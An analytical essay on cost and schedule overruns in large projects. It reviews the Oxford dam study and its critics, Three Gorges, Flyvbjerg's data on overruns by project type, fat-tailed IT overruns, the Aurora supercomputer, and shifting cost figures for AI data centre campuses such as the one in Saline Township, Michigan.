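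The Višegrad figure is probably too high. Ansar and colleagues say the dam cost 110 times its budget before adjusting for inflation, because of hyperinflation. An overrun of 5,142 percent means it cost about 52 times its budget after adjusting for inflation. If both figures are right, prices only about doubled over the course of the spending, which is hard to reconcile with hyperinflation.

But one outlier does not explain the high average overrun. The 245 dams were estimated to cost an average of $700 million and ended up costing an average of $1,462 million, both in 2010 prices. Their combined cost was therefore about 109 percent above their combined estimates, and a small dam with a huge percentage overrun has little effect on that figure.

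*Big is Fragile* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2016) describes how planners can miss the risk of an extreme result. In 1981 the World Bank tested whether the Guavio hydroelectric project in Colombia would still pay if its costs rose by 15 percent. They rose by about 500 percent in real terms, and the utility that owned the dam went bankrupt. Other projects at this scale have succeeded. Builders finished the civil works for the first phase of the Kariba dam, between Zambia and Zimbabwe, in four years and within budget, and the dam had more generating capacity than planned.

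### Planned duration and inflation

Ansar and colleagues also looked for characteristics known in advance that predict a dam's overrun. They tested a long list and kept two for their cost model, the planned construction time and the country's long-term inflation rate. The model has this form, where ln is the natural logarithm:

estimated cost / actual cost = 1.402 − 0.100 × ln(planned months) − a term for inflation

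A lower ratio means a larger overrun. Inflation's effect is odd because the researchers had already adjusted the costs for inflation. They treat a country's inflation rate as a sign of how well its government manages the economy.

"Should We Build More Large Dams?" gives two examples, both for a dam like Diamer-Bhasha with a ten-year schedule. The model predicted an overrun of 44 percent in Pakistan, where long-term inflation was about 8 percent, and 16 percent in the United States. Changing only the planned duration gives the other rows of this table.

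| Planned duration | United States | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | −2% | +17% |
| 10 years | +16% | +44% |
| 15 years | +22% | +53% |

A project with a two-year plan would therefore have an expected overrun 24 to 36 percentage points lower than one with a fifteen-year plan. Ansar and colleagues summarise the effect as 5 or 6 percent for each extra year, but over 13 years that would add up to 65 to 78 points, at least about double the result from their equation. Because the equation uses a logarithm, going from two years to three raises the expected overrun much more than going from fourteen to fifteen.

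This is weak support for assuming that a fast project will stay on budget. The 95 percent confidence interval for the duration effect runs from about a fifth of the point estimate to nearly twice it. Planned duration alone accounts for less than 3 percent of the variation in overruns, after the researchers' adjustment for extreme values. The average dam was planned to take six years, and presumably few were planned to take as little as two years or as long as fifteen, so the figures at both ends of the table rely on extrapolation.

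Duration is also partly a proxy for size, because bigger dams have longer schedules. Scheduling a fifteen-year project for two years does not make it cheaper. The lower figure is relevant only to projects that builders can finish quickly, as some AI companies hope to do with their campuses.

A separate model of delays may be more useful for that comparison. Other things being equal, dams with longer walls had longer delays, while those with more generating capacity had shorter ones. Ansar and colleagues suggest this is because builders have to fit a wall to the ground on site, while factories make generators in standard units. The Kárahnjúkar project in Iceland, for example, used six identical 115-megawatt generators. This is a conjecture, but it fits the general experience that standard parts are easier to schedule than custom construction.

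### Objections to the dam study

Engineers and other researchers heavily criticised the 2014 study, most seriously because nobody outside the research group can check the data. In ENR's *Critics counter Oxford research on viability of large dams*, Ansar said the group could not share its database because it was using the data for future case studies. Tom O'Rourke, an engineering professor at Cornell, called it "unusual and questionable" to withhold data after making claims based on them.

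The data could settle at least one discrepancy. Ansar and colleagues give average overruns of 11 percent for 40 North American dams and 104 percent for dams elsewhere. Together these average 89 percent, not the reported 96. The university's press release, *Should we build more large dams* (Blavatnik School of Government, 2014), gives 90 percent. The difference is too small to change the argument, but it helps explain why outsiders want to see the list.

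Adama Nombre, the president of the International Commission on Large Dams, objected in Water Power Magazine's *Oxford study on large dams* that 245 dams could not represent 50,000. A random sample of 245 would be large enough for most purposes, but how the dams were selected is a bigger concern. Governments that borrow from development banks may have more trouble building dams than governments that can pay for their own, and the banks' records would then overstate the usual overrun.

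Nombre also argued that the six sources the researchers name could not produce such a high average, and suspected that they had added 20 or 25 extreme cases from elsewhere. Other researchers have found lower averages. Julian Kirchherr, a water researcher at Oxford, told ENR that the World Commission on Dams had found an average overrun of 56 percent across 81 dams, and that two studies of projects financed by the World Bank had each found 27 percent. Ansar replied that his median was also 27 percent, but that does not explain why his average is so much higher than the other studies' averages.

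The engineer Brian Sadden thought the average should not have been the headline figure. In an email printed in Good Authority's *More controversy on the economic costs of dams* (2014), he called it disingenuous to quote the mean of such a skewed distribution. Flyvbjerg replied only that complaints should go to the journal. Sadden is right that 96 percent does not describe a typical dam, but the median he prefers does not show how large the worst overruns were. The P80 uplift reflects the risk of a large overrun and would hardly change if the researchers removed Višegrad.

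Critics also doubted that dams from the 1930s were a good guide to modern ones. Ansar and colleagues had tested for improvement over time and found none. Two of the critics then helped collect newer data for *Cost and schedule overruns in large hydropower dams* (Plummer Braeckman, Disselhoff and Kirchherr, 2019), which found an average cost overrun of 33 percent for dams started and completed since 2000, compared with 46 percent for earlier ones. The average delay fell from 37 to 18 percent. Only the improvement in delays was statistically significant.

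The cost figures from Plummer Braeckman and colleagues are not directly comparable with the 96 percent. They measured overruns against the last estimate before construction, when the owner arranges finance. That estimate can be later and more accurate than the one at the decision to build, which tends to lower the measured overrun. They also included inflation, which tends to raise it, and when sources disagreed about an overrun, they took the highest figure.

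The hydropower industry objected mainly that the study left out benefits. The International Hydropower Association's *Do the benefits of sustainable hydropower outweigh the costs?* (2014) points out that dams can run for many decades at low cost and also provide flood control, navigation and water. Kirchherr added that ordinary cost-benefit analysis often covers only 25 years, although a dam may last a century.

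The study did take some account of benefits. Planners had typically expected benefits to be worth 1.4 times the costs, and nearly half of the dams overran by at least 40 percent, enough to cancel that margin. For the 84 hydroelectric dams on which Ansar and colleagues had data, benefits fell short of forecasts by 11 percent on average. But their judgment of which dams failed relies on the planners' own valuation of the benefits. If this was too low, some of those dams may have been worth building. This matters much less for forecasting a dam's cost than for deciding whether to build it.

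### Where Three Gorges falls

Three Gorges is almost certainly not one of the 245 dams. The sample ends in 2007, and the last of the original 26 generators started in 2008. The published statistics on generating capacity also rule it out. The sample's average capacity is 487 megawatts, with a standard deviation of 1,255. Including Three Gorges at its full 22,500 megawatts would by itself push the standard deviation above 1,400. Even the original generators alone, at about 18,200 megawatts, would not fit if the sample also includes Itaipu, the dam between Brazil and Paraguay that the researchers often cite.

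The dam can therefore be compared with the sample as a separate case. The study compares the actual cost with the estimate at the decision to build, both in prices of the same date and without interest. No available pair of figures for the dam meets all of these rules, so the table ranks the pairs that come closest. The ranks are rough because they are interpolated linearly between the published percentiles.

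| Comparison for Three Gorges | Overrun | Rough rank among the 245 dams | Main departure from the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised static budget against the static budget of about 1994 | +14% | Better than three in five | Baseline is too late, and neither figure is an actual cost |
| Static spending to the end of 2008 against the 1992 estimate | +116% | Worse than four in five | Spending was incomplete, and price dates probably differ |
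| Revised static budget against the 1992 estimate | +137% | Worse than five in six | Final figure is a budget, and price dates probably differ |
| Dynamic spending against the 1994 dynamic budget | −15% | Not comparable | Includes inflation and interest |

Three Gorges falls in either the better half of the distribution or the worst fifth, depending on the baseline. The 1992 baseline, from the project's approval, is closer to the study's rules, but comparisons with it probably still include some inflation. If prices rose by 20 percent between the date of the 1992 estimate's prices and May 1993, the 137 percent overrun would fall to 97 percent, just below the P80. Prices would have had to rise by 86 percent to bring it down to the median of 27 percent. So Three Gorges probably did worse than most dams when measured from its approval, but was not among the extreme cases.

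The dynamic figures would put the dam among the quarter that stayed within budget. The International Hydropower Association made this kind of comparison in its reply to the study, saying that Three Gorges had come in 30 billion yuan under budget. That figure is close to the 31 billion yuan gap between the 1994 dynamic budget and dynamic spending, without transmission lines. The saving was real, but it cannot be compared with the study's overruns, which exclude inflation and interest.

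Three Gorges was also unusual because its forecasters overestimated inflation. Across the study's sample, forecasters expected prices to rise by an average of 2.5 percent a year, but prices rose by 18.9 percent. Ansar and colleagues calculate that a planner would need a P80 uplift of 176 percent, instead of 99 percent, to cover unexpected inflation as well. Because the error at Three Gorges was in the opposite direction, its dynamic total is a poor guide to other dams.

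For a dam with a 17-year plan, the regression predicts an overrun of about 24 percent under American conditions and 56 percent under Pakistani ones. China's long-term inflation probably lies between the two countries'. Three Gorges' overrun was below this range when measured from 1994 and probably above it when measured from 1992, so the project neither confirms the model nor counts strongly against it.

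The schedule is easier to compare with those of other dams. All the original generators at Three Gorges were running in about 7 percent less time than planned, while about four in five dams in the sample finished late. But if the ship lift counts as part of the original project, Three Gorges took about a third longer than planned, slightly worse than the median delay of 27 percent.

### Other Chinese infrastructure

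Moderate cost overruns with little delay are common in China, at least for roads and railways. *Does infrastructure investment lead to economic growth or economic fragility?* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2016) studied 95 Chinese projects from 1984 to 2008, using the same kind of cost rules as the dam study. Three quarters went over budget. The average overrun was 30.6 percent, and the median was 18.5 percent, not far from the 14 percent at Three Gorges since 1994.

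The researchers compared the Chinese projects with 806 transport projects in rich democracies and found no significant difference in cost overruns, but the Chinese projects had much smaller delays. They ran 5.9 percent over schedule on average, with a median of zero, while those in rich democracies averaged 42.7 percent, with a median of 23 percent. The Chinese projects also took less time overall, averaging 4.3 years compared with 6.9.

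Ansar and colleagues think Chinese dams kept closer to schedule probably because officials and contractors had strong incentives to finish quickly, even if that harmed safety, quality or the people they displaced. More realistic planning is a less likely explanation, because it should have improved the cost estimates too. They have some qualitative evidence for the incentives, such as heavy-handed resettlement and poor road safety, but they did not test the explanation statistically.

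They also call the cost comparison preliminary, because they could not adjust for the projects' size or start date. The Chinese data come from World Bank and Asian Development Bank loan documents and include no dams or high-speed railways. Projects that the Chinese government financed without these lenders may have had a different record.

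## Other kinds of project, from solar farms to a supercomputer

The dam records belong to a much larger collection. Since the 1990s Flyvbjerg and his colleagues have gathered the planned and actual costs of more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries, the oldest from 1910. He and the journalist Dan Gardner summarised them in *How Big Things Get Done* (2023). The mean cost overrun was 62 percent. The strategy+business review of the book, *Why do large projects go over budget?*, also quotes its finding that 91.5 percent of projects went over budget, over schedule or both.

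Neither figure helps much with a particular project. The 91.5 percent includes both a project that finished a month late and one that cost five times its estimate. The 62 percent depends on which projects the researchers collected. Percival's *When IT Projects Go Wild* describes a later version of the data, in which 5,360 of the 11,011 projects were in IT. The average cost overrun for a single type of project ranges from 1 percent for solar farms to 238 percent for nuclear waste storage.

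### Overruns by type of project

Flyvbjerg and Gardner give figures for 25 types of project, eight of which are in the table. They count a project as part of the tail if it went at least 50 percent over budget. The last column, which is not in the book, is calculated from the other three and is approximate because of rounding.

| Project type | Mean overrun | Share in the tail | Mean overrun in the tail | Implied mean of the rest |
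|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympic Games | 157% | 76% | 200% | +21% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% | 204% | +17% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% | 37% | 186% | +10% |
| IT | 73% | 18% | 447% | −9% |
| Rail | 39% | 28% | 116% | +9% |
| Roads | 16% | 11% | 102% | +5% |
| Wind power | 13% | 7% | 97% | +7% |
| Solar power | 1% | 2% | 50% | 0% |

If a planner adjusts a $10 billion estimate by the average overrun for its class of project, the expected cost is $10.1 billion for solar farms, $13.9 billion for a railway and $22 billion for nuclear power stations. The choice of class can therefore affect the forecast more than anything the planner knows about the project.

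Project types differ much less outside the tail. The means in the last column differ by at most 30 percentage points, while the overall means differ by up to 156. This is partly because the last column excludes every project that overran by half or more. Even so, choosing a reference class is largely a judgement about how often projects of this kind go badly wrong, and how badly.

The book's figures exclude inflation. According to the book's note on method, reprinted by Friedemann in *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*, the researchers took each estimate as late as they could, just before the final decision to invest. Overruns measured from earlier estimates would have been larger, sometimes several times larger.

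The Olympics are an exception, because their baseline is the budget in the city's bid, made about seven years before the Games. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (Flyvbjerg, Stewart and Budzier, 2016) describes how a later baseline can hide an overrun. London won the 2012 Games with one budget, roughly doubled it two years later, finished slightly below the new figure and announced that the Games had come in under budget. The mean Olympic overrun of 156 percent comes from only 19 of the 30 Games held between 1960 and 2016, because the others lacked usable figures for both budget and cost. Without Montreal, which overran by 720 percent in 1976, the mean would drop to about 125 percent.

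The book's figure for hydroelectric dams, 75 percent, is lower than the 96 percent average in the study of 245 large dams. Without Višegrad, that study's average would also be 75 percent, though this may be a coincidence, since the two samples differ.

### Why solar farms keep to their budgets

Flyvbjerg and Gardner found five types of project without a fat tail: solar farms, wind farms, fossil-fuel power stations, transmission lines and roads. Their main explanation is modularity, which means making something large out of many copies of something small. Factories assemble solar cells into panels, and crews on site bolt panels together until the farm is big enough. A wind turbine has four main factory-made parts: a base, a tower, a set of blades and the housing for the generator. In Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles*, Flyvbjerg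 says modularity is why both technologies tend to have predictable costs. If a crew installs the first turbine badly, the mistake costs little and the crew does better on the second.

Nuclear power stations are close to the opposite. Engineers usually adapt each one to its site, and thousands of custom parts have to work together before the owner can sell any electricity. Nobody can run part of a reactor first to see what needs changing. Japan began building its Monju reactor in 1986, and a fire closed it in 1995, the year it was finished. The government spent about $12 billion on the plant before abandoning it in 2016.

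Buildings can be partly modular too. The architects of the Empire State Building kept its floors as similar as they could, so that crews repeated the same work 102 times. The building opened on schedule in 1931 and cost $41 million instead of the expected $50 million.

Short building times are the second part of the explanation, because a longer project is exposed to more elections, recessions and changes of mind. If the chance of a serious shock is 10 percent a year, a two-year project has a 19 percent chance of facing at least one, and a ten-year project has a 65 percent chance.

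The evidence on whether longer projects have larger overruns is mixed, even within Flyvbjerg's group. In *Overspend?*, Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013) studied 1,355 public-sector IT projects and found that each extra year added 4.2 percentage points to the average cost risk. A larger study by the group in 2022 found no significant difference in overruns between short, medium and long IT projects. For dams, planned duration explained less than 3 percent of the variation in overruns.

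Flyvbjerg and Gardner also recommend planning slowly and then building fast, and give the Mexico City metro as an example of the reverse. The city began building one line before finishing the master plan so that the line would open before the mayor left office. An overpass on the line collapsed in 2021, which three investigations attributed to rushed, shoddy work.

Digging is another source of overruns, because builders don't know exactly what is in the ground until they reach it. Flyvbjerg's team studied high-speed railways that had gone far over budget and found archaeology and geology among the causes. Seattle ordered the world's largest boring machine for a road tunnel under its waterfront. The machine broke down after 1,000 of the 9,000 feet, and recovering and repairing it took two years and cost another $143 million. Denmark's Great Belt link, which combined bridges with a rail tunnel,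 overran by 55 percent overall, but the tunnel overran by 120 percent.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers worked it out after they had seen the ranking, and its categories are loose. The book treats a motorway as modular because it consists of many similar sections. A railway also consists of many similar sections, yet its average overrun is more than twice as high. Solar farms also benefited from panel prices that fell for most of the period in which they were built, so even a developer with a careless estimate could come in under it. The table cannot separate the effect of modularity from the effect of falling prices, and a planner who relies on modularity alone may be crediting it with savings that came from cheaper panels.

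Research from outside Flyvbjerg's group supports the ranking. A team at Boston University compiled 662 energy projects from 83 countries, built between 1936 and 2024 for a total of $1.358 trillion. pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers* (2025) reports that nuclear power was again the riskiest investment and solar the safest. Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects* describes an earlier study of power stations and transmission lines, in which over 75 percent of projects went over budget, the mean overrun was 66 percent, and wind and solar also did best.

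### The tail of IT overruns

IT projects have about the same average overrun as hydroelectric dams, but their overruns are distributed very differently. In the 2025 data, only about 41 percent of IT projects went over budget, compared with 97 percent of nuclear power stations and every Olympics. In the book's figures, however, 18 percent of IT projects overran by more than 50 percent, and their mean overrun was 447 percent.

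If a company started 100 IT projects with a budget of $1 million each, and they followed the book's averages, the 82 ordinary projects would cost about $75 million in total, $7 million less than planned. The other 18 would cost about $98 million, more than the 82 combined.

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) give the fullest account of the data in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*. They asked 367 firms for records, and 29 agreed. Some of those were consultancies with many clients, so the records covered 2,739 projects at 872 firms. Freedom of information requests to the American government produced another 2,653 projects. Both estimated and actual costs were available for 4,677 projects in all. The median project cost exactly what its owner had estimated, but on average, projects cost 1.8 times their estimates.

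The largest overrun in the sample was on a small job to customise workflow software. Its budget was $1,500 and it cost $425,000, about 280 times as much. That job accounts for 6 of the 80 percentage points in the average overrun, because the average gives every project the same weight, whatever its size.

Mean overruns varied widely within the class. They were 40 percent in the private sector and 110 percent in the public sector, and 30 percent for the systems companies use to run their accounts and operations, compared with 120 percent for supply-chain systems. But the tails of the overrun distributions for the different types did not differ significantly, so a few extreme projects could have produced much of the gap.

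The average also shifts from one sample to the next. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) found a mean overrun of 27 percent across 1,471 projects, but one in six overran by an average of 200 percent. Eleven years later the mean was 80 percent, and the 2020 British update reported 42 percent after its analysts dropped the most extreme cases. Differences in how the projects were collected may explain some of this variation, but a very fat tail would also make the average vary between samples.

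### What a power law does to an average

Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that the large IT overruns follow a power law. Among projects in the tail, the share that cost more than x times their estimates is

share = (x / x₀)^−a

where x₀ is the point at which the tail begins and a is the tail exponent. The smaller the exponent, the fatter the tail. If a is 1, half as many projects exceed any given multiple of the budget as exceed half that multiple. If a is 2, a quarter as many do.

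The next table shows why this matters, using 1,023 hypothetical projects that each have a budget of $1 million and cost at least twice that. To keep the sums simple, costs can only be $2 million, $4 million, $8 million, $16 million and so on.

| Cost of each project | Projects, if numbers halve | Total cost | Projects, if numbers quarter | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 512 | $1,024 million | 768 | $1,536 million |
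| $4 million | 256 | $1,024 million | 192 | $768 million |
| $8 million | 128 | $1,024 million | 48 | $384 million |
| $16 million | 64 | $1,024 million | 12 | $192 million |
| $32 million | 32 | $1,024 million | 3 | $96 million |
| $64 million to $1,024 million | 31 | $5,120 million | 0 | $0 |
| Average per project | | $10.0 million | | $2.9 million |

If the number of projects falls to a quarter with each doubling of cost, each row adds half as much to the total as the one above it, and the average levels off. A sample of about a million projects would give $3.0 million instead of $2.9 million. If the number only halves, each doubling of cost adds another $1,024 million to the total, so the average keeps rising as the sample grows. With about a million projects it would be $20 million. An average of such data mostly reflects how many projects are in the sample.

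Real IT projects seem to lie close to the dividing line. The 2022 study's best estimate of the tail exponent was 1.3 for projects that cost more than twice their cost estimates. At that exponent the tail has an average, which is 2 × 1.3 / 0.3, or 8.7 times the estimated cost. At an exponent of 1.1, the average would be 22 times the estimated cost. The standard deviation of the exponent was about 0.2, so both averages are consistent with the data.

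A newer paper from the group, *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025), compared 23 types of project and estimated the exponent for IT at 0.92. IT was the only type at or below 1, where the theoretical average becomes infinite. The 2022 paper prints its exponent as 2.3, but it uses a different convention that gives a number exactly one higher, so the estimate fell from 1.3 to 0.92.

The 2022 paper also states that an average IT overrun does not exist. This is a stronger claim than its main result supports, because the best fit does have an average. The fit has no average only if the tail is assumed to start much higher, somewhere between about 7 and 19 times the estimate, where the data include fewer projects.

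The true average for finished IT projects is finite, because owners cancel a project when they run out of money or patience, and the data leave cancelled projects out. But a sample of a few thousand gives a poor estimate of that average. As with dams, the median and the P80 are more dependable.

A bell curve badly underestimates how often IT projects run far over budget. Budzier and Flyvbjerg calculated that under a thin-tailed model, about 99 in 100 public projects should cost between 30 percent less and 25 percent more than their budgets, but 18 percent overran by more than 25 percent.

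Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the tail comes from connections between the parts of a system. They simulated a project with 300 components, about half of them connected to nothing. One component had links to 75 others and another had links to 25. In each of 5,000 runs, a random component went over budget, and the overrun spread to whatever depended on it. The project totals roughly fit a power law. The simulation shows that this mechanism could produce such a tail, but doesn't establish that it caused the one in the real data. The simulated power law began at about 29 times the planned cost, while the real one began at twice the estimate.

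### The dispute over the data

In *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (2018), Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui attacked the oldest part of the database, the study of 258 transport projects. They objected to its baseline, its sample and its explanation of the overruns, and used the word "myth" or "myths" at least 15 times. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and 12 colleagues replied in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018).

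The critics preferred to use the budget at the time of the contract as the baseline, rather than the budget at the decision to build. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered persuasively that the right baseline depends on the question. The contract price is suitable for judging a contractor, but an analyst who wants to find out whether the people who approved a project knew what it would cost has to use the figure they had when they approved it.

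The critics also calculated that a representative sample would have needed 383 projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues correctly replied that population size hardly matters, since an opinion poll in Iceland needs about as many people as one in the United States. But they also said that any sample size is enough once the results are statistically significant, and a significance test cannot detect the bias that arises if some kinds of owners are more likely to hand over their records.

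Both sides accept that the sample is not representative. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say they pointed this out in the original study. They argue that the bias makes overruns look too small, because well-run organisations keep better records and those with embarrassing results keep theirs private. That is reasonable, but auditors and journalists may also leave more records of projects that went wrong, which would make overruns look too large.

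The IT data allow a partial check on the effect of volunteering. The private firms volunteered their records, while the American agencies had to release theirs by law, and the overruns from the two sources did not differ significantly. A strong effect would probably have shown up as a difference, although government and private projects differ in other ways that might have hidden it.

The argument about causes lasted longer. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, argued that the evidence for the planning fallacy rests on artefacts of the method. *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?*, the appendix to a book on large projects, lists design changes, added scope and rising prices as the usual reasons for higher costs. Flyvbjerg and colleagues regard these as symptoms, and think the root cause is biased planning that failed to allow for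 them. The two accounts are easier to reconcile than the tone of the exchange suggests, because a design change can be the immediate reason for a higher cost even if a more realistic planner would have expected some design changes.

The critics' simplest complaint was that outsiders cannot see the data. Flyvbjerg and colleagues agreed that data should ideally be public, but said that sources often insist on confidentiality. In *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database*, published in the Journal of Benefit-Cost Analysis, Välilä (2024) called the database the most extensive source of its kind and considered its value for studying forecasting errors "beyond question". He also noted that the researchers don't explain in their published papers exactly how they adjusted for inflation or converted currencies. Välilä based his favourable opinion on those papers and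 did not audit the underlying records.

He mainly criticized a further claim, that large forecasting errors show many projects should never have gone ahead. Suppose a railway costs 50 percent more than planned and carries 10 percent fewer passengers. Its ratio of benefits to costs is then 0.9 / 1.5, or 60 percent, of the forecast ratio. If the planners had expected benefits worth twice the cost, the railway is still worth 1.2 times what it cost. The database measures benefits only by demand in the first year, so it cannot show what they are worth over the life of a project.

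The ranking of project types looks sound because separate teams have found much the same order. The exact percentages are less certain, because other researchers found much lower average overruns for dams than Flyvbjerg's group did, and nobody outside that group can find out why. A forecaster could reasonably rely on the database for the finding that nuclear power stations overrun far more than solar farms, but should not treat the 120 percent figure as precise.

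### The Aurora supercomputer

Most of the IT projects in these studies were business software, and half had budgets below $700,000. A supercomputer is much more like an AI training cluster. Both consist of thousands of processors with fast links between them, and buyers of both often order chips that the supplier has not yet made. Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, is a well-documented example.

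The US Department of Energy announced the Aurora supercomputer in April 2015. Argonne National Laboratory's *Introducing Aurora* gave the price as $200 million, the peak speed as 180 petaflops (180 quadrillion arithmetic operations per second) and the delivery date as 2018. Intel was the main contractor, and the supercomputer maker Cray would assemble the system. A smaller machine, Theta, would arrive in 2016 so that scientists could start adapting their programs.

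Nobody built that version of Aurora. It depended on a future Intel processor, Knights Hill, which Intel cancelled in 2017. In March 2019 the U.S. Department of Energy (2019) announced a contract with the same two companies for a different machine of the same name. It would cost over $500 million, run at one exaflop (1,000 petaflops), and arrive in 2021. VentureBeat's *Intel claims Aurora will be the first U.S. supercomputer to hit 1 exaflop* called the new machine the second iteration of the project.

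The second version was also late. It needed a new graphics processor, and in 2020 Intel admitted that the chip's manufacturing process was behind schedule. In 2021 the company raised the planned peak speed to about two exaflops. It finished installing the hardware in June 2023. In May 2024 Aurora passed one exaflop on the standard benchmark with 87 percent of the machine running. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had been the first machine in the country to pass one exaflop, two years earlier. Argonne opened Aurora to the wider research community in January 2025.

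| | 2015 plan | 2019 plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price to the government | $200 million | over $500 million | about $500 million |
| Speed | 180 petaflops | 1,000 petaflops | about 2,000 petaflops at peak |
| Price per petaflop | $1.1 million | $0.5 million | $0.25 million |
| Ready for use | 2018 | 2021 | January 2025 |

The price rose by 150 percent between the two plans, but the second machine was to be more than five times as fast, so the increase is not a like-for-like cost overrun. The price per petaflop fell by about 55 percent, but this overstates the saving, because computing gets cheaper every year and any buyer who waited from 2015 to 2019 would have received more for the money. The 2019 contract is the fairest baseline for the machine that exists, and the government's price barely changed from it.

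The project did worse on schedule. If "2021" meant the end of that year, the 2019 plan allowed about 33 months. The hardware took 51 months to install, an overrun of about 50 percent, and researchers in general had to wait 70 months, an overrun of about 110 percent. Measured from 2015, the wait was more than two and a half times as long as originally planned.

So the price stayed the same while the delivery date slipped and the specification changed. That is roughly what a buyer should expect from a fixed-price contract for a machine whose chips don't exist yet. The supplier cannot charge more, so it delivers late and may offer extra performance to make up for the delay. Scientists who had planned to use Aurora in 2018 spent years on smaller or older machines, a loss that doesn't appear in any budget.

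Intel seems to have borne much of the financial loss. In October 2021 it told investors to expect a charge of about $300 million in its federal contracting business. Intel did not name Aurora as the reason, but the trade press concluded that it was. If the whole charge was for Aurora, and Intel had priced the contract to break even, the machine cost about 60 percent more to build than Intel had planned. A database of public projects that used the 2019 contract as its baseline would record an overrun of about zero.

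## AI campuses: announced and actual costs and dates

The government's price for Aurora left out whatever the machine cost Intel. Announced costs for AI campuses have similar gaps, because several companies usually pay for one site. A developer raises money for the land and buildings, a cloud company such as Oracle leases them and fills them with computers, and an AI company such as OpenAI pays to use the computers. Michigan Public (2025) quoted the Financial Times on a common form of this arrangement, in which an investment firm sets up a separate company that owns the data centre and leases it to Oracle. The developer's and the cloud company's figures for the same campus can differ by a factor of nearly three, even if both are honest.

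### What a gigawatt costs

The industry measures campuses by the electric power they can draw. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI, a research group, maintains a database of AI data centres. The database's guide, *Methodology*, puts the cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the power available to the computers and their network. Servers and networking account for $26 billion of that. The other $12 billion pays for buildings, cooling, electrical equipment, land and utility works such as substations.

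A year earlier, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, which leaves out networking and other supporting equipment, so the difference does not necessarily mean that prices fell. Epoch AI assumes that IT power is 1.14 times server power, which makes the older figure equivalent to $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Facility power also includes cooling and electrical losses, and both documents put the cost at about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. Multiplying a campus's total power in gigawatts by $44 billion therefore overstates its cost by nearly half.

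Analysts at the research firm Bernstein estimated $35 billion per gigawatt in 2025 and gave a more detailed cost breakdown. The table combines their shares from the blog Techflie (2025) and *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. The dollar amounts and the last row are calculated from these figures.

| Part of the campus | Share of cost | Cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics processors, the main AI chips | 39% | $13.7 billion |
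| Generators and turbines | about 6% | $2.1 billion |
| Transformers | about 5% | $1.8 billion |
| Backup batteries and related equipment | about 4% | $1.4 billion |
| Cooling | about 4% | $1.4 billion |
| Data storage | 1–1.5% | $0.4 billion |
| Networking, other server parts, buildings, land and the rest | about 41% | $14.2 billion |

Bernstein estimated that all mechanical and electrical systems make up close to a third of the total cost, about the same share as in Epoch AI's figures ($12 billion of $38 billion).

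Neither estimate necessarily covers a campus with its own power station. Epoch AI notes that its separate model of annual running costs assumes grid electricity, and that generating power on site would probably make the facility more expensive. It also applies the same cost per watt to every site in its database, so its totals are useful for comparing campuses but cannot show whether a particular campus went over budget.

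### Saline Township

In October 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and the developer Related Digital announced a campus on farmland in Saline Township, Michigan. Over the next nine months, six different figures for its cost or value became public.

| Date | Figure | Given by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $4.8 billion | Settlement of a lawsuit | Valuation that the township later used for a tax break |
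| October 2025 | over $7 billion | Wall Street Journal | Not stated |
| December 2025 | $10 billion | Financial Times | Not stated |
| April 2026 | $16 billion | Related Digital | The campus that Oracle will lease |
| June 2026 | $56 billion | Bridge Michigan | The whole complex, presumably with computers |
| July 2026 | $43 billion | Oracle | Taxable property, including equipment |

The increase from $7 billion to $16 billion, or 129 percent, did not come from a larger project, because the buildings hardly changed. Before the announcement, the Sun Times News described a plan for three halls of 540,000 square feet each. At the announcement, Bridge Michigan reported three halls of 550,000 square feet each, with 1.4 gigawatts of power. Six months later, ENR's *Oracle's $16B Michigan Data Center Secures Financing as Power Contracts Face Appeals* gave the same floor area and 1,383 megawatts.

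The increase may still not be a 129 percent overrun. In *A data center went from a $7 billion price tag*, Tolomia (2026) attributes it to higher prices for land, labour and equipment, and reports that Related Digital did not answer questions about the difference. Those prices did not rise fast enough to explain the whole increase. In the industry survey she cites, almost half of respondents reported tender prices 6 to 15 percent higher than a year before, and a fifth reported larger increases. Adding 15 percent to $7 billion brings it to only about $8 billion. Interest could add about $2 billion, assuming two years at 7 percent on the $14 billion of bonds that Bank of America sold for the project. About $6 billion remains unexplained.

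The first figure, $7 billion, was probably too low for what the companies were building. Epoch AI usually assumes that the facility power of a site like this is 1.4 times its IT power. On that assumption, the campus has about 990 megawatts of IT power, and its buildings, cooling and electrical equipment should cost about $12 billion. The $7 billion figure is about 40 percent below that estimate, and the $16 billion figure is about 35 percent above it. Either the early figure left something out, such as the electrical fit-out, or somebody badly underestimated the cost. The budget that Related Digital's board approved would show which, but nobody has published it.

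The next increase, from $16 billion to $43 billion, seems to come mostly from including the computers. Related Digital (2026) gave $16 billion as the cost of the campus it was building for Oracle, and Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Related Digital on Lease and Financing* (2026) confirms that the deal is based on a lease. Michigan Public's *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center* (2026) reported that Oracle's $43 billion was a valuation for tax on both real and personal property, and personal property includes equipment. The $27 billion difference is close to Epoch AI's modeled cost of about $26 billion for the computers at a site of this size.

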